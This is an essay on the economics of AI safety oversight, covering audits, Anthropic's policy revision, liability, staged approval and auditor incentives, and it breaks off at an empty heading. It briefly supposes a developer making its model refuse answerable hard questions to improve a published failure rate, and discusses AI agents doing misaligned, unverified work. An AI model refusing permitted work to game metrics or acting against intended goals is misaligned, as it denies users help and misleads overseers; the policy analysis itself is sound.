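Even with voluntary audits, competitive pressure to cut safety work persists when buyers do not reward that work, as when it protects people other than the buyer and seller. It also persists when safety work takes time. A developer that delays a model for six months to finish its safeguards gives its rivals time to win its customers, and a good audit report afterwards may not bring them back. Developers would be more willing to wait if they knew their rivals had to wait too.

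### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic gave a reason of this kind when it weakened its safety policy in February 2026. Since September 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had required stricter safeguards for more capable models. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, dropped that commitment but kept the safeguards already in use.

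Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that the risk to society depends on all developers, so if one paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's announcement (2026) adds that the company's tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

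These are a company's explanations of its own retreat, so they deserve some suspicion. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes the change as part of a trend in which leading AI companies weaken their commitments as profit incentives grow. The two accounts are compatible, since companies that fall behind lose profit.

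The commitment had also been weaker than many people thought. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers did not make similar commitments. The blogger thezvi replies in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people still relied on the promises, and that breaking them makes future coordination harder. Either way, a company cannot repeal a law, but it can withdraw a voluntary commitment as soon as keeping it becomes expensive.

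Williams and Freund mention another of Anthropic's justifications, that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. Any developer that assesses itself under such a rule has the same incentive. An outside auditor with the power to make that declaration would at least take the decision away from the firm that bears the cost. Version 3.0 requires outside review of the company's risk reports only when a report covers an exceptionally capable model and its public version leaves out important information.

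In the new policy, Anthropic also makes promises that depend on its competitors. It will delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has a clear lead. It will also delay if necessary to match its competitors' safety, provided it has strong evidence that *all* competitors with such models can make a strong case for their safety. Anthropic's July 2026 policy still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

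Anthropic cannot satisfy the condition about competitors by buying an audit of itself, and the condition stays unmet if even one rival refuses an audit. A mandate could supply the missing evidence about rivals. Its value would then come partly from what developers learn about one another. Grossman and Milgrom's argument leaves out this benefit because it assumes that only buyers need to be convinced.

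A developer can pause releases without a mandate, and its share price does not always fall when it does. On 30 November 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Its shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). However, one day's share price is weak evidence about what a long pause would cost, and Anthropic's chief executive did not present voluntary restraint as sufficient. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed principles for legislation alongside the company's own measures (Amodei, 2026).

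### A rule for one firm changes another's effort

A mandate also has to specify which firms it covers. The clinic's note-taking system, for example, may involve a developer that trains the underlying model and an application firm that adapts it to medical notes. Both can work on the system's safety, and each pays attention to what the other is required to do.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, shows that a rule that applies only to the application firm can make the product less safe. In the simplest case, the developer brings the model to some level of safety and the application firm adds more. The product's revenue equals its final safety level, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

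If the two firms split the revenue equally, each adds 0.25 to the product's safety, for a total of 0.5, because adding more would cost a firm more than its half of the extra revenue. Now suppose a regulator requires the application firm to deliver at least 0.49, slightly less than the firms already achieve together. The developer can then stop working on safety, because the application firm must reach 0.49 by itself. The developer's profit rises from 0.19 to 0.245, the application firm's falls from 0.19 to almost nothing, and the product's safety falls to 0.49. With an equal split, the paper's formulas imply that any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 would reduce safety in this way.

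In *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East), Laufer illustrates the mechanism with food suppliers, who may relax their own checks if restaurants must inspect every ingredient and the suppliers have no duties.

Rules for both firms can do much better. If the developer must bring safety to 0.5 and the application firm must raise it to 1, each adds 0.5 and earns 0.25. The product is twice as safe as without regulation, and both firms make more money. A promise would not have achieved this, because once the developer had done its share, the application firm would have earned more by doing less than it promised. Firms therefore have a selfish reason to ask for regulation.

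*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) replaces the single application firm with several that compete for customers. The developer first chooses how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms add their own safety training and then compete. Accidents cost the firms money, while the developer benefits from safety only through the fees.

Competition makes the application firms do more safety work than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. The formulas imply that with five firms selling moderately similar products (a similarity of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), a firm gains about 2.3 times as much from its own safety work as the industry does. More competition can still reduce the total amount of safety work, because it shrinks each firm's profits and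 with them the return on safety work.

The developer tends to do too little training, because the training helps every firm but the developer recovers only part of that benefit in fees. Together, the firms would be willing to pay for more training, but each negotiates separately and none pays for the benefit to the others.

Tsoy considers several remedies. A subsidy for the developer's safety work could solve the problem of separate negotiations, and the regulator could recover part of the money by taxing the firms that benefit. Higher fines for accidents make the firms value safety more, but reduce profits. An audit that holds the developer to a minimum level of training also works. The firms then do less themselves, but never cut back by more than the developer adds. If the minimum is too high, the developer may leave the market.

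That result offers only limited support for audits because Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement. In the model, the audit always works, the fines are large enough, and the regulator pays only a fixed administrative cost. The paper describes what a flawless audit mandate would achieve but does not establish whether real auditors could come close. It also covers only the everyday errors that more training data can reduce, and excludes catastrophic risks.

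In Tsoy's model, a rule for application firms never reduces safety, whereas in Laufer and colleagues' model it can. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simple cost function and to their not modelling competition and bargaining directly. The order of events probably matters too. Laufer and colleagues have the firms agree on their shares before anyone works on safety, so a developer that does less still collects the same share. In Tsoy's model, the firms negotiate after the developer has trained its model, so the developer can charge more for a safer one. Tsoy's order seems more realistic where a developer sets its fees after finishing a model.

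Neither model includes the credence problem. In Laufer and colleagues' model, revenue rises with actual safety, and in Tsoy's, the firms know how safe the AI model is when they negotiate. The two models are useful for deciding *whom* to audit, and their results suggest including the developer of the underlying AI model. A mandate that covered only the application firms could lead the developer to do more safety work, as in Tsoy's model, or less, as Laufer and colleagues found. A requirement on the developer limits how far its effort can fall.

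### Hygiene grades and surgeons' report cards

Governments have forced sellers to disclose quality in other markets, with mixed results. In 1998, Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurants to display in their windows. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) that inspection scores rose, restaurants' revenue became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20 per cent. Scores improved both in cities that required restaurants to display the cards and in cities that let them choose.

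That last finding fits the argument about silence. Inspection was compulsory, so every restaurant had a grade, and diners could be suspicious of one that didn't post its grade. The finding suggests that a law might need to require only the audit, and could let developers decide whether to publish, if buyers knew that every developer had a result.

Later evidence does not support the health benefit. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), by Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader, re-analysed the case with more complete hospital records and new data on reported illnesses. It found the same apparent improvement in other southern Californian counties, which had not changed their grading. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before the grades began, so illness was bound to fall afterwards.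 Hygiene scores did rise, but this could reflect more lenient inspectors as well as cleaner kitchens.

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began to publish report cards showing surgeons' death rates after heart bypass surgery. *Is More Information Better?* (2003), by David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite, compared elderly heart patients in those states with patients elsewhere. The report cards improved the matching of patients to hospitals, but they also led doctors and hospitals to select healthier patients for the operation. The states adjusted the death rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon can see signs of risk that do not appear in the statistics. Sicker patients had worse outcomes and spending rose, and the paper concluded that the policy reduced welfare, at least in the short run.

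AI developers could respond in the same way to a published failure rate. A developer might turn away the clinics with the most difficult records, or make its model refuse hard questions it could usually answer well. An auditor who checked the developer's safety work instead of counting its failures would not reward it for avoiding difficult customers. However, the developer could still concentrate on whatever work the auditor planned to check.

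## Liability and harm to people outside the sale

Informing buyers cannot be enough when an AI system harms people who never bought it. A criminal may use a model to defraud a pensioner, and a leak of medical notes may hurt patients more than the clinic that bought the system. Economists call harm to third parties a negative externality. Even a clinic that knows exactly how safe a system is has no financial reason to pay for safety that protects only other people, unless the law creates one.

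### The audit example with a victim

In the last section's example, a safe model costs 5 to supply and is worth 10 to a buyer, while an unsafe one costs 2 and is worth 4. Half of all developers always build safe models, and the other half build whatever earns more. Now suppose each unsafe model also costs outsiders 6, and an audit costs 4.

A safe model still creates a surplus of 5. An unsafe one creates a surplus of 2 for the buyer and the developer but does 6 in harm to outsiders, so its total surplus is −4. If half the models on the market are safe and half are unsafe, the average surplus is 0.5.

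Without a mandate, developers may not buy audits. As before, an audit raises the price of a safe model by only 3, from 7 to 10, which is less than the audit's cost of 4. If nobody buys one, the surplus stays at 0.5. Neither developers nor buyers take into account the 6 that outsiders lose.

Now suppose the law makes every developer buy an audit and publish the result. An unsafe model sells for 4, so after paying 2 for supply and 4 for the audit, its developer loses 2. A safe model sells for 10, and its developer earns 1 after paying for supply and the audit. Every developer therefore builds safe models, and the surplus after the audit cost is 5 − 4 = 1.

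Without the harm to outsiders, this mandate lowered the surplus per sale from 3.5 to 1. Buyers and developers together still lose that 2.5, but outsiders now gain an average of 3 per sale. At this audit cost, the mandate is worthwhile if an unsafe model causes outsiders more than 5 in harm. Buyers in the example pay the full amount a model is worth to them, so developers bear the whole loss and have good reason to oppose the law.

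The average surplus in the voluntary market can also fall from 0.5 to −1.5. This happens if buyers assume that any model without an audit is unsafe and pay only 4 for it. Careful developers then have to buy audits to avoid losing money. Careless developers still earn more by skipping both the safety work and the audit, so outsiders suffer as much as before.

### When only outsiders are at risk

The disclosure mandate works here only because buyers also value safety. An unsafe model does 12 of harm, 6 to the buyer and 6 to outsiders. Suppose instead that outsiders bear all 12. A buyer then values either model at 10, and a bad audit report does not lower the price. A careless developer that has to pay for an audit either way earns 4 on an unsafe model and 1 on a safe one, so it keeps selling unsafe models, just as careless developers did when too few buyers read the reports.

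| Average surplus | Buyer bears 6, outsiders 6 | Outsiders bear all 12 |
|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mandatory audit, published result | 1 | −3.5 |
| Mandatory audit, and only safe models allowed | 1 | 1 |

In the second column, disclosure just adds the cost of an audit to every sale. The law has to require safe models and use the audit to check that developers comply.

Between these two cases, disclosure is enough if the buyer bears more than 3 of the 12 in harm, because a safe model costs 3 more to supply. The buyer's share may be about half for a system that summarises medical notes, since a clinic also suffers from errors. It is probably close to zero for safeguards against misuse, and some buyers even prefer a model without them because they intend to misuse it.

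A required standard also makes the auditor's job harder. An auditor who is only informing buyers has to confirm which work the developer did, but enforcing a standard also requires somebody to decide how much work is enough to protect people outside the sale.

### Buyers who care about strangers

Some buyers will pay more for products that do less harm to others, such as dolphin-friendly tuna. *Saints and Markets* (Timothy Feddersen and Thomas Gilligan, 2001) models a market in which buyers care about this harm but cannot verify it, which makes it a credence attribute. Activists supply the missing information. If buyers believe them, a firm that avoids the harm can charge more than one that does not.

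When outsiders bear all 12 of the harm in the example, buyers must be willing to pay more than 3 to prevent it, so they must value preventing a dollar of harm to a stranger at more than 25 cents. If only some buyers care that much, careful developers can serve them while careless ones serve everyone else.

Activists can replace a mandate only if they can find out what buyers want to know. They can test a released AI model from outside, but they cannot see what happened in the developer's laboratory. An audit mandate could give inspectors that access. Buyers may also doubt activists' reports, since a group that opposes AI has a reason to call every model dangerous.

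A boycott also does less to prevent misuse than to prevent bad fishing. If a diner stops buying tuna from a careless fleet, the fleet catches slightly less. If a clinic rejects a careless developer's model, the developer loses a customer, but criminals can still use the model, so the clinic's refusal may not prevent any fraud.

### What liability would do in the example

Liability can make a developer consider people outside the sale even if no buyer does. In the laboratory markets, liability protected only the buyer. Here, liability means that the developer must also compensate anyone else its system harms.

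In the earlier case, an unsafe model costs the buyer 6 and outsiders 6. Buyers cannot tell safe models from unsafe ones, so both sell at the same price. A developer saves 3 by building an unsafe model but must pay outsiders 6. Careless developers therefore switch to safe models, buyers come to expect this and pay 10, and the surplus is 5.

That is far better than the surplus of 1 under mandatory audits, because nobody pays to audit a developer that was careful anyway. Liability also lets the developer, which usually knows its own model best, choose what safety work to do. An auditor mostly looks for dangers already on a list, while a developer that must pay for any harm has a reason to look for unlisted ones.

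But in the example, liability makes the safe model more profitable only if the developer expects to pay for more than 3 of the 6 in harm. How much it expects to pay depends on whether victims can prove the harm, whether someone can trace it to the developer, and whether the developer can pay.

### Proving the harm

A patient whose medical notes contain an invented allergy can show a court the false entry and the treatment that followed. With other harms, nobody has a case. If a model helps spread false information before an election, millions of people may each be slightly worse off, but none of them can show by how much.

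Liability can deter developers from skipping tests even when failures are rare. A developer that can afford the damages should fear a 1 per cent chance of paying 600 as much as the certainty of paying 6. However, a rare failure may take years to appear, and by then the people who decided to skip the tests may have collected their bonuses and left.

The kind of liability also affects what victims have to prove. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it was careless, so the court has to judge the developer's safety work, which the buyer could not do. An audit report from before the accident would be valuable evidence, so audits can make liability work better instead of replacing it.

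### Paying for the harm

Liability deters less when the harm could exceed everything a developer owns, as catastrophic harm can. Suppose a developer has one customer, and the average loss of 6 to outsiders comes from a 1 per cent chance of losing 600. If the developer owns only 200, it expects to pay 1 per cent of 200, or 2. It saves 3 by building the unsafe model, so it does. If the harm is instead a 0.1 per cent chance of losing 6,000, the average loss is still 6, but the developer expects to pay only 0.2. For the same average loss, the deterrent nearly disappears as the harm becomes rarer and larger.

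A law could require developers to buy insurance to cover damages, but this would work only if insurers were willing to sell it. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, note that major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies.

Unlike liability, a required audit constrains even a small developer with little money to lose, because a developer that fails the standard cannot sell its model. But auditors also have trouble assessing the risk of catastrophes, because they have few past cases to learn from.

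### Tracing the harm to a developer

Victims also have to identify who caused the harm. When a hospital's computers fail after a criminal attack, investigators may find the malicious code but not learn which AI model helped write it. Even if they identify the model, its developer can blame the criminal, or the firm that adapted the model and removed a filter.

Suppose any of four developers' models could have written the code that caused the harm, and a court divides the damages equally among the developers. A developer that builds an unsafe model saves 3 and adds 6 to the harm but pays only 1.5 of that, so it has no financial reason to be careful. If the court makes nobody pay because nobody can prove whose model wrote the code, liability gives developers no incentive to be careful at all.

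Guerreiro and colleagues argue for precautions before release because harm is hard to measure and to attribute to a particular model. An audit examines the developer's own work, so it doesn't require tracing an accident to a model. It can also help with tracing later accidents by checking that the developer keeps records of how people use its model.

Liability is therefore most attractive when errors are frequent and visible and the developer can afford to pay for them. Catastrophic misuse may meet none of these conditions, so the case for a required standard is stronger there than the case for liability, despite the standard's cost.

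### Why firms check too little

A firm that uses AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) also has to decide how carefully to check their work. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that such firms check too little whenever they bear only part of the resulting harm. The harm comes from work that is both misaligned with what people intended and unverified. Its total is

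(1 − *τ*)(1 − *s*)*L*,

where *L* is the amount of work that agents do, *s* is the share of it that people can verify, and *τ* measures how closely the agents follow human intentions, from 0 to 1. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Trojan Horse" externality, because the unverified work looks useful when it enters the economy.

Each firm increases its checking effort *v* until

*κ*′(*v*) = *ϑ*(1 − *τ*)*L* × *s*′(*V*).

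The left side is the marginal cost of checking, which rises with the firm's effort *v*. On the right, *s*′(*V*) is the rate at which the verified share grows with all firms' total effort *V*, and *ϑ* is the fraction of the social cost that the firm bears. Checking is efficient only if *ϑ* is 1. Suppose the marginal cost equals *v* and the right side without *ϑ* is 8. The efficient effort is then 8, but a firm that bears a quarter of the social cost chooses 2, and one that bears none of it chooses 0.

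In the audit example, weaker liability had no effect until the developer's share fell to half, and then safety work stopped. Here every reduction in liability leads to less checking. This seems closer to real safety work, because a firm can cut tests one at a time.

Catalini and colleagues also describe checking as a public good, because one firm's work produces tools, precedents and knowledge about safety that other firms can use. A firm that paid for all its own accidents would still ignore this benefit to its rivals, so even perfect liability for accidents might not raise *ϑ* to 1. That is a reason to require or subsidise some checks even where courts work well.

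Some work is expensive for anyone to verify. In the same model, the cost of verifying a task is

*w* × *t* / *S*,

where *w* is the wage of the people who check, *t* is how long the result takes to show, and *S* is their experience. If the result takes twice as long to show, verification costs twice as much. Delay also makes it harder for victims to prove a claim, so audits and liability are both weakest against slow harms.

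Catalini and colleagues suggest limiting the total harm directly. If society will accept harm of at most *X*, a firm may use agents only up to

*L* = *X* / ((1 − *τ*)(1 − *s*)).

If *τ* is 0.9, a firm that raises the verified share from 50 to 75 per cent may use twice as many agents. The limit therefore gives firms a reason to check even when no victim could sue. But somebody has to measure *τ* and *s*, and a firm would profit from overstating both. The argument is also theoretical, and Catalini and colleagues only sketch this part of it. It explains why firms might check too little but does not estimate the size of the shortfall.

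### Mandatory testing joined to liability

Regulators can both act before release and make developers pay for harm afterwards. An early version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), recommended this combination. In their model, one developer decides how novel to make its AI system. A more novel system is more useful, but its effects on outsiders are less certain. The developer can release it to everyone at once or first test it on a small group, which reveals the harm exactly.

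The developer would suffer part of any harm its system causes, but it considers only its own share. Let *u* be the value of the system to a user, *N* the number of households, and *h* the harm that each person suffers for every user of the system. Once the test has revealed *h*, the developer wants to release the system if *u* ≥ *h*. Release is socially desirable only if *u* ≥ (*N* + 1)*h*, because the harm falls on all *N* households and the developer. In a large population, the developer therefore wants to release many systems whose total harm exceeds their value to users.

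Mandatory testing alone does not solve the problem, because the developer can release the system despite an alarming result. Giving a regulator the final decision on release prevents that, but the developer still designs a system that is too novel. Full liability corrects every decision without a testing rule, because the developer then counts all the harm as its own.

More realistically, a developer cannot pay more in damages than its revenue. Suppose a system would earn 10 and has a one-in-ten chance of doing 300 of harm. The expected harm is 30, which exceeds the revenue, so nobody should release the system untested. But the developer would pay at most 10, and only one time in ten, so it releases the system because it expects to pay 1 and keep 9.

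With a mandatory test, the developer learns whether the system is harmful before deciding whether to release it. If the system is harmful, the developer would have to hand over all of its revenue, so it gains nothing from a release. If the system is harmless, the developer releases it and earns 10. Limited liability was far too weak without the test, but with it, liability is enough to remove the incentive to release a harmful system.

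Guerreiro and colleagues found that mandatory testing with limited liability came close to the best possible outcome. The remaining drawback is that testing delays systems that are safe enough to release without it. They considered this delay minor because a test usually takes up a small part of a system's life.

### Why the newer versions prefer staged approval

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) had already replaced this recommendation with a two-stage policy, which the May 2026 version keeps. In the first stage, a regulator either permits full release or limits the system to a certain number of test users. In the second stage, the regulator uses the test results to decide whether to permit a wider release or order a withdrawal. The 2026 version is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

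One reason for the change is that developers and regulators now disagree about the risk. Suppose the developer of the system above believes that the chance of harm is one in a hundred. Even if it had to pay the full 300, it would expect to pay only 3 and would release the system. Full liability therefore does not deter a developer that greatly underestimates the risk.

A tax based on the regulator's own estimate of the harm avoids part of this problem. In the model, the best such tax leads developers to make the right decision about final release. It fails at the testing stage, because optimistic developers overestimate what they will earn after a successful test and so test on too many people. The ideal tax would depend on each developer's optimism, but a developer could pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. Limiting the number of test users works whatever the developer believes.

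Testing is also less reliable in the newer model. A test may produce no information, and even a successful one leaves some uncertainty. Suppose the system passes but still has a 5 per cent chance of causing the 300 in harm. The expected harm is 15, more than the 10 that the system is worth. A developer that can lose only its revenue expects to pay 0.5, so it goes ahead. The combination that Guerreiro and colleagues recommended in 2023 therefore no longer works, even if everybody agrees about the risk. A regulator can still refuse permission.

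A third change makes approval look better than it did in 2023. In the newer model, the developer has already designed its system, so it no longer chooses how novel to make it. Approval fell short in the earlier version because of that choice. The newer result therefore does not show that approval would stop developers from designing systems that are too risky. A sensible reading of the two versions is that regulators should control release and that some liability should remain to influence what developers build.

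Guerreiro and colleagues also measure welfare by the regulator's beliefs. If the regulator is wrong, approval will block useful systems as effectively as harmful ones. They accept that liability works well when developers know much more about the risks than regulators do, the two sides mostly agree, and courts can enforce payment. Staged approval becomes more attractive when developers and regulators disagree strongly, developers cannot pay, or victims cannot prove who harmed them.

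Some developers already limit releases voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave restricted access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to learn about the risks before a wider release. Under staged approval, a regulator, rather than the company, would decide when enough is known about the risks.

The second stage matters only if a release can be reversed. Otherwise, the regulator can only compare the expected benefits and harms beforehand and permit or forbid the release. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, is irreversible because anyone can keep a copy. Even when a developer can withdraw its model, the regulator's decision is only as good as the test results, and the developer has an interest in favorable results.

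## Whether the auditor can be trusted

An outside auditor's report is better than a developer's own account of its tests only if the auditor has no reason to flatter the developer. Most of the examples so far assumed an honest and careful auditor. In practice, the firm being audited usually chooses and pays the auditor.

### An audit is a credence good too

When an auditor reports that she found no serious problem, the clinic cannot tell, even after using the system, whether there was none or she barely looked. The audit is therefore itself a credence good, and an auditor can cheat in the same ways as a mechanic, by running too few tests, billing for tests she never ran, or selling tests nobody needs.

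An auditor's incentives are in one respect worse than a garage's, because the customer may not want good work. A car owner suffers if the repair he pays for is bad, but when a careless developer pays for a bad audit, its customers and the public suffer. Such a developer may prefer a lax auditor, and a reputation for leniency then brings the auditor business instead of driving it away. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* adds that many organisations that assess AI models are small, so they can easily come to depend for income on the companies they assess.

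### What a false pass is worth

Suppose an auditor has found a serious problem. If she reports it, the developer hires someone else next year and she loses future profits of *R*. If she hides it, there is a probability *q* that somebody finds out, and she then suffers a penalty *P*, which includes fines and the loss of other clients. An auditor who cares only about money hides the problem if

*R* > *q* × *P*.

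Suppose the developer would bring the auditor $200,000 in profit a year for five years, so *R* is $1 million. If the chance of discovery is 5 per cent, the penalty has to exceed $20 million to keep the auditor honest. An audit firm with $5 million in assets cannot pay that, just as a small developer cannot pay for a catastrophe.

She may also prefer not to look at all. Let *c* be the cost of thorough tests and *d* the chance that they would reveal a problem. Skipping the tests saves her *c* for certain, and she risks the penalty only if there was something to find. She skips them if

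*q* × *P* < *R* + *c*/*d*.

If the tests cost $50,000 and one developer in ten has a serious problem, the expected penalty for missing a problem must exceed $1.5 million, or $6 million if only one developer in a hundred has one. An auditor therefore has less reason to check developers as they become more careful.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Before the financial crisis, the banks that bundled mortgages into bonds chose and paid the agencies that rated those bonds, while investors relied on the ratings. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities that Moody's, one of the largest agencies, gave its top grade in 2006 were later downgraded.

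That alone doesn't prove that the fees corrupted the grades, because the agencies also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies that give better evidence. Griffin and Tang compared two teams that judged the same kind of complex debt at a single agency. The internal surveillance team was more accurate than the team closer to the business, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

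Although a few large agencies dominated this market and each had a valuable reputation to lose, their ratings were unreliable. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement that required upfront payment for ratings, but issuers could still choose their own agency. Duflo and colleagues surveyed reforms in auditing and credit ratings and knew of none that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors, and they tried such a reform themselves.

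### Four changes in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. The rules look strict on paper, since an audit firm may examine the same plant for at most three years in a row and the regulator can strike off a firm that files false reports.

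Nobody trusted the audit results. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently reporting measurements they hadn't taken.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They left about half under the usual system and changed four things for the rest:

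- **Assignment:** the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- **Payment:** the auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which covered the cost of the work and a small profit.
- **Back-checks:** engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
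- **Accuracy pay:** in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ran back-checks at plants under the usual system, so they could compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups. In the table, "just below the limit" means 75 to 100 per cent of the limit.

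| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Soot and dust: auditors' readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust: independent readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants: readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| All pollutants: average understatement, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for soot and dust, but independent readings showed that 59 per cent exceeded it. Auditors apparently preferred figures that were low enough to pass but not suspiciously low. The reform cut false passes by about four-fifths across all pollutants.

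The reform also led plants to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, a survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the reformed system. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the usual system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

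The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. This fits the way the regulator punished plants, since honest reports changed behaviour where a bad report had consequences. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 per cent of its actions against plants at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of its actions against plants just above it.

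Duflo and colleagues estimate costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300, but warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions. They introduced the changes together, so they cannot say how much each contributed, and they doubt that some would work alone. For instance, an auditor could simply keep the higher pay if nobody back-checked her work. Even with back-checks, a reputation for leniency would win her clients if she were not randomly assigned to plants.

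### From factory chimneys to AI models

The inequality explains why the package worked. Random assignment and payment from a central pool meant that an auditor's future fees no longer depended on the report, so *R* fell close to zero. Back-checks raised *q*, and paying auditors for accuracy added a penalty that did not require anyone to prosecute them.

A legislature could copy the first two changes for AI fairly easily by charging developers a levy and having a public office assign the auditors. But with only a few qualified auditors, the same auditors would keep auditing the same developers. Duflo and colleagues suggest making assignments last longer than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as an auditor of an AI developer would.

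Back-checks are harder to copy for AI. Two engineers who sample the same pipe should get similar numbers, and Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant, which made a false pass easy to define. A second team could rerun an auditor's tests on the same version of an AI model, if the developer gave the team the same access. But much of an AI audit consists of judgements, such as whether a developer's safety argument is convincing, and a disagreement between two experts doesn't show that either was lenient.

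The experiment lasted only two years, and the back-checkers might have started colluding with the auditors if it had run longer. About 30 per cent of plants filed no audit in a given year under either system. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that auditors report quite differently when someone other than the plant chooses and pays them.

### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose keeping private examiners but putting them under government supervision. A government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator but could choose which one. Gillian Hadfield also co-wrote the 2019 paper on AI developers' incentives to invest in safety, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which such a scheme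 would regulate.

They argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, while industry bodies lack the democratic authority to decide how much risk the public should bear. Licensing would let governments set the acceptable level of risk and give private firms a reason to invent better methods of oversight. For example, a firm that regulates banks might build software that continually samples a bank's transactions and checks how the bank's AI systems handled them.

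In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (AI Frontiers, 2026), law professor Gabriel Weil objects that such schemes usually let developers choose and pay the organisations that certify them. Competition could then favour the organisations that demand the least of their clients. Several recent US bills use a version of this design.

Hadfield and Clark's answer is that the government audits the private regulators too. A regulator whose clients approve too many fraudulent payments fails to show the required results and can lose its licence. This is a good answer for frequent harms but a much weaker one for catastrophes. If a lax regulator's clients together have a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster each year, there is a 99 per cent chance that they will cause none in ten years.

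A government could also assign the regulators to developers, as in Gujarat. That would weaken the competition for clients that Hadfield and Clark rely on to produce new ideas. Regulators might compete on accuracy instead, but only if somebody ran enough back-checks to measure it.

### Government inspectors

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) recommends that public bodies do the most sensitive audit work. It studies nine audit systems in risky industries, mostly in the United States. Public bodies did more of the work where information was sensitive, rules were expensive to check, risks were uncertain, and accidents could hurt many outsiders. In aviation, public officials help design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials only supervise them.

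Advanced AI meets all four conditions, at least for some tests. Stein and colleagues therefore want public bodies directly involved in safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors, under public oversight, could check a developer's management and security and run tests that require only ordinary use of the model.

A government auditor does not need the developer's business next year, but may still do a poor job. Gujarat's court introduced private audits because government inspections appeared to have failed. A government may also be lenient with its own country's developers if it wants them to beat foreign rivals. It also has to compete with those developers for staff, and Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds, comparable to the numbers in nuclear safety.

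Stein and colleagues reply that the state should limit what it does itself. Few companies build the most advanced models, so the number of critical audits could stay manageable, and industry fees could help pay for them. This seems reasonable, but the nine cases only show who audits what. The researchers did not measure whether public inspectors caught more problems than private ones, and they say their staffing figures are rough.

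### Insurers instead of auditors

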